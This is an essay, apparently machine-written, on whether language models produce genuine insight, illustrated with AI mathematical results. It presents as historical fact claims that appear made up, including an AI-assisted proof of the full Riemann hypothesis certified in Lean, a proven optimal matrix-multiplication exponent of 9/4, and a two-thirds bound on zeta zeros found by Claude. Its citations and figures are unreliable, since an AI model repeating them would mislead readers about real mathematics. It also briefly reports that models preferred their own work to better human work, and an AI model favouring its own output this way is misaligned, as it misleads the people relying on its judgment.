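The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had an insight, even though others already knew it. With language models, it is safer to require that an idea be new to the world, because they are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely rule out that a known idea came from it.

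In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, but the ideas were their own. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a stronger example of machine insight. In 2016 it played a winning move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Go has far too many possible continuations for AlphaGo to have found the move by trying them all.

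In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the solutions in existing papers that the keeper of a list of Erdős's problems hadn't known about. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash.

A model could have taken even an unpublished result from someone's private work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. A mathematician who had been working on the problem suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished research. OpenAI denied this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The First Proof challenge tries to avoid such doubts by using questions that mathematicians have answered in their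 own research, but whose answers they have not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes one of its models' attempts at the first ten questions in February. The company thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably right. A couple of the questions had taken their authors years to answer.

### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had posed. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, with instructions to resolve the problem even if it was open. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro.

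The model must have had some way of choosing promising lines of argument, because there were far too many possible proofs to search them all. A single page of 500 words, each chosen from 1,000, could be written in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, and many of the proofs are more than 100 pages long. The model also failed on about nine problems in ten, or at least OpenAI published nothing about them. This fits Rich and colleagues' results about Dr. Conjectura, which suggested that a thinker without a reliable method can still succeed by guessing well and checking.

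Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its model's mathematics manuscripts within a day because of a mistaken sign and corrected 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and considered seven relevant. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. That would show how often the model succeeds on each kind of problem.

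In November OpenAI's model settled a question about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations for grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reached 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and it then proved that no method can do better.

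The proof connects matrix multiplication with an apparently unrelated task, checking whether a list contains the same item twice. It starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items, as Kasanmascheff describes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. If anyone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, they could combine many of these networks into one too small to do the checking.

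This is a problem for Felin and Holweg's argument. The papers the model learned from must have contained many statements that the exponent was probably 2, but the model proved that it wasn't. In May, another OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Felin and Holweg could reply that a mathematician can overturn received opinion by reasoning alone, whereas the Wright brothers had to build something and test it. That difference is real, but it has more to do with access to experimental equipment, such as a wind tunnel, than with the ability to form a theory.

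### How Claude got to two thirds

The best-documented case is a smaller result from August towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The function takes a point on a plane and returns another point, and its zeros are the points for which it returns 0. The hypothesis is that all the zeros lie on one vertical line, apart from some that are well understood. By 2020 mathematicians had proved this for 5/12 of the remaining zeros, or about 42%. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), by Anthropic's model Claude, raises the proportion to two thirds.

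All the records since 1974 had used the same method. Claude started from a different one, which Hugh Montgomery had introduced in 1973 to study how the zeros are spaced. Montgomery used the prime numbers to calculate a certain sum over pairs of zeros. The calculation doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis, but he had to assume the hypothesis to interpret the answer, because zeros off the line could contribute negative amounts. The mathematicians Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had asked in print what would follow if somebody could remove that assumption.

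Claude's idea was to put the information into a matrix and count its positive eigenvalues. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space in different directions. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also contributes at most one. The prime numbers approximately determine the sum of all the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares.

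Suppose a stretch of the plane contains 1,200 zeros. The eigenvalues then add up to about 1,200 and their squares to about 1,600. At least 900 of the eigenvalues must be positive, because if fewer positive values had the same total, their squares would add up to more. If 600 zeros are on the line and the other 600 form 300 pairs, they can supply exactly 900 positive eigenvalues. If fewer zeros were on the line, there wouldn't be enough positive eigenvalues, so at least half the zeros must be on the line. This result already beat the record, and a stronger inequality that uses more information about the pairs raised the proportion to two thirds.

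The people involved helped in several ways, but they did not supply this idea. Jarred Sumner, the user, had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and encouraged it to believe in itself. Claude answered that confidence couldn't replace a proof, then started 23 copies of itself on different lines of attack. One copy was trying to limit the number of negative eigenvalues for another purpose. It found that this gave no useful information, but noticed that counting the positive ones would. Claude first thought the result was probably wrong and assigned three more copies to look for particular kinds of mistake. When they found none, Sumner asked whether the proportion could go any higher, and another copy found the stronger inequality. Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge then checked the argument and related it to earlier work, and Eric Easley directed the translation into Lean.

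The result meets all four conditions. Lean verified it, and a broad but far from exhaustive literature search found no earlier use of the idea, although Enrico Bombieri had made a related observation about negative eigenvalues in 2000. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the session's records, reports sixty launches of such copies.

### The Riemann hypothesis

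Three months later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the whole hypothesis. Lean's developers and the community that maintains its mathematical library certified the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, the next day. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people value problems like this one because they are fairly sure a solution would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

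Alpöge contributed more than Sumner had. In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he chose the general approach of combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for other objects using repeated zeros, but this technique has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. To study the numbers up to X, the chain would need about √X links. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

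This was a collaboration, and nobody can say exactly how much credit each partner deserves. But the idea about the chain came from Claude, and it wasn't a routine calculation.

### Models that have read only old books

Felin and Holweg's thought experiment about 1633 suggests a direct test, which is to train a model on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed stopping the training data at 1911 and checking whether a model arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

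In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues used a simple program to look for new thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They trained it on the summaries of scientific papers, so that it placed words used in similar contexts close together. They then looked for materials whose names were close to "thermoelectric" but which nobody had studied for that purpose. When they used only papers published before a given year, the program's top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely as other unstudied materials to be investigated as thermoelectrics within the next five years. The program didn't explain why any of them should work, but the old papers contained useful hints that no reader had put together.

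In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released *talkie*, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on English texts from before 1931. They showed it a few examples of computer programs, which didn't exist in 1930, and asked it to write others. It could write only very simple ones. For example, when given a program that encoded a message by shifting letters, it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The same year Michael Hla trained a smaller model on texts from before 1900 and described to it the experiments that had led to quantum theory and relativity. It occasionally produced a promising statement, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but it didn't develop a theory.

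These failures are little evidence of what a better model could do. Few texts from before 1931 are available digitally, so models trained on them are far weaker than current ones, and *talkie* couldn't write the simple programs that current models write easily. The successes are uncertain too, because later knowledge is hard to keep out. An old book may have a modern introduction or the wrong date, and an early version of *talkie* had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The person who describes the experiments to the model also knows which of them turned out to matter.

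The mathematical results of 2026 avoid most of these problems. A model trained on everything written up to its own time, including much about why the Riemann hypothesis was difficult, helped find a proof that didn't exist in any text. The result on distances between points has also had something like a repeat experiment. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a November study in which another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reached the result independently in eight attempts.

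### Knowing which experiment to do

Most research doesn't start with a precise question that someone else has chosen. Two studies from late 2026 measured how well models judge what is worth doing, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. It designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, measured by the computing its experiments used. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

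In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

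The difference probably comes from what each task left undecided. In TasteVal the goal was settled, and a good experiment brought it closer with few resources. Epoch's researchers also have to decide what would interest a reader. OpenAI's paper on matrices contains an example of this weakness. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found, among the paper's intermediate steps, a major result about the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats. Researchers had been stuck on that kind of problem since the early 1970s. The model's proof depended on the result, but neither the model nor OpenAI had presented it as a discovery.

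The weakness is only partial, however. Claude recognised that the remark about positive eigenvalues was important, although it had been looking for something else. Several mathematicians also suggested that OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the questions in the October release. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they were so specialised or went against expert opinion. OpenAI hasn't said whether the model posed them.

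### Is it all recombination?

A sceptic can accept that the proofs are new but still say that the models only rearranged what people had already written. The two-thirds result fits this description well, because only the combination of its parts was new. Montgomery's calculation was more than fifty years old, the facts about eigenvalues came from standard mathematics, and other people had already asked the question.

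Human insight also often comes from combining existing ideas. In the early 1880s the French mathematician Henri Poincaré was studying a new type of function and took a break from this work to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of a geometry that others had already developed. He later wrote that mathematical creation consists of making useful combinations and avoiding the many useless ones. If combining existing ideas well counts as insight when Poincaré does it, it should also count when Claude does.

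It is hard to think of a human idea that isn't a combination of other ideas, though a sceptic might ask machines for one. The Wright brothers, for example, were bicycle makers who studied birds and read Lilienthal. Machines have also begun to combine ideas from other machines. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with a result from OpenAI's October release.

A better objection is that an insight should help people understand something. After the Navier-Stokes solution, James Maynard of Oxford University told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research and said the paper wasn't written for humans. Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at *Quanta Magazine*, complained that AI models "just skip to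 the end". In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), she says that mathematicians choose problems for the ideas they expect to find along the way.

This is a serious loss for mathematics, and for Deutsch a proof without an explanation would be worth much less. But the loss doesn't occur in every case. The core of the two-thirds argument fits in a paragraph of arithmetic, and people can teach it to students. A 17-million-line proof may also contain ideas that mathematicians can state briefly once they find them.

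Two differences from human insight are harder to dismiss. First, Poincaré kept what he had learned and built on it for decades, whereas a model's weights don't change after a discovery unless developers retrain it. Second, nearly all of the strongest examples come from mathematics and computing, where a program such as Lean can check a model's work. Historians and economists have no such program, and even in physics, checking a new theory may take years of experiments. Models have had far less practice at producing ideas where nobody can mark the answers, and Epoch AI's results suggest that they are still worse at it.
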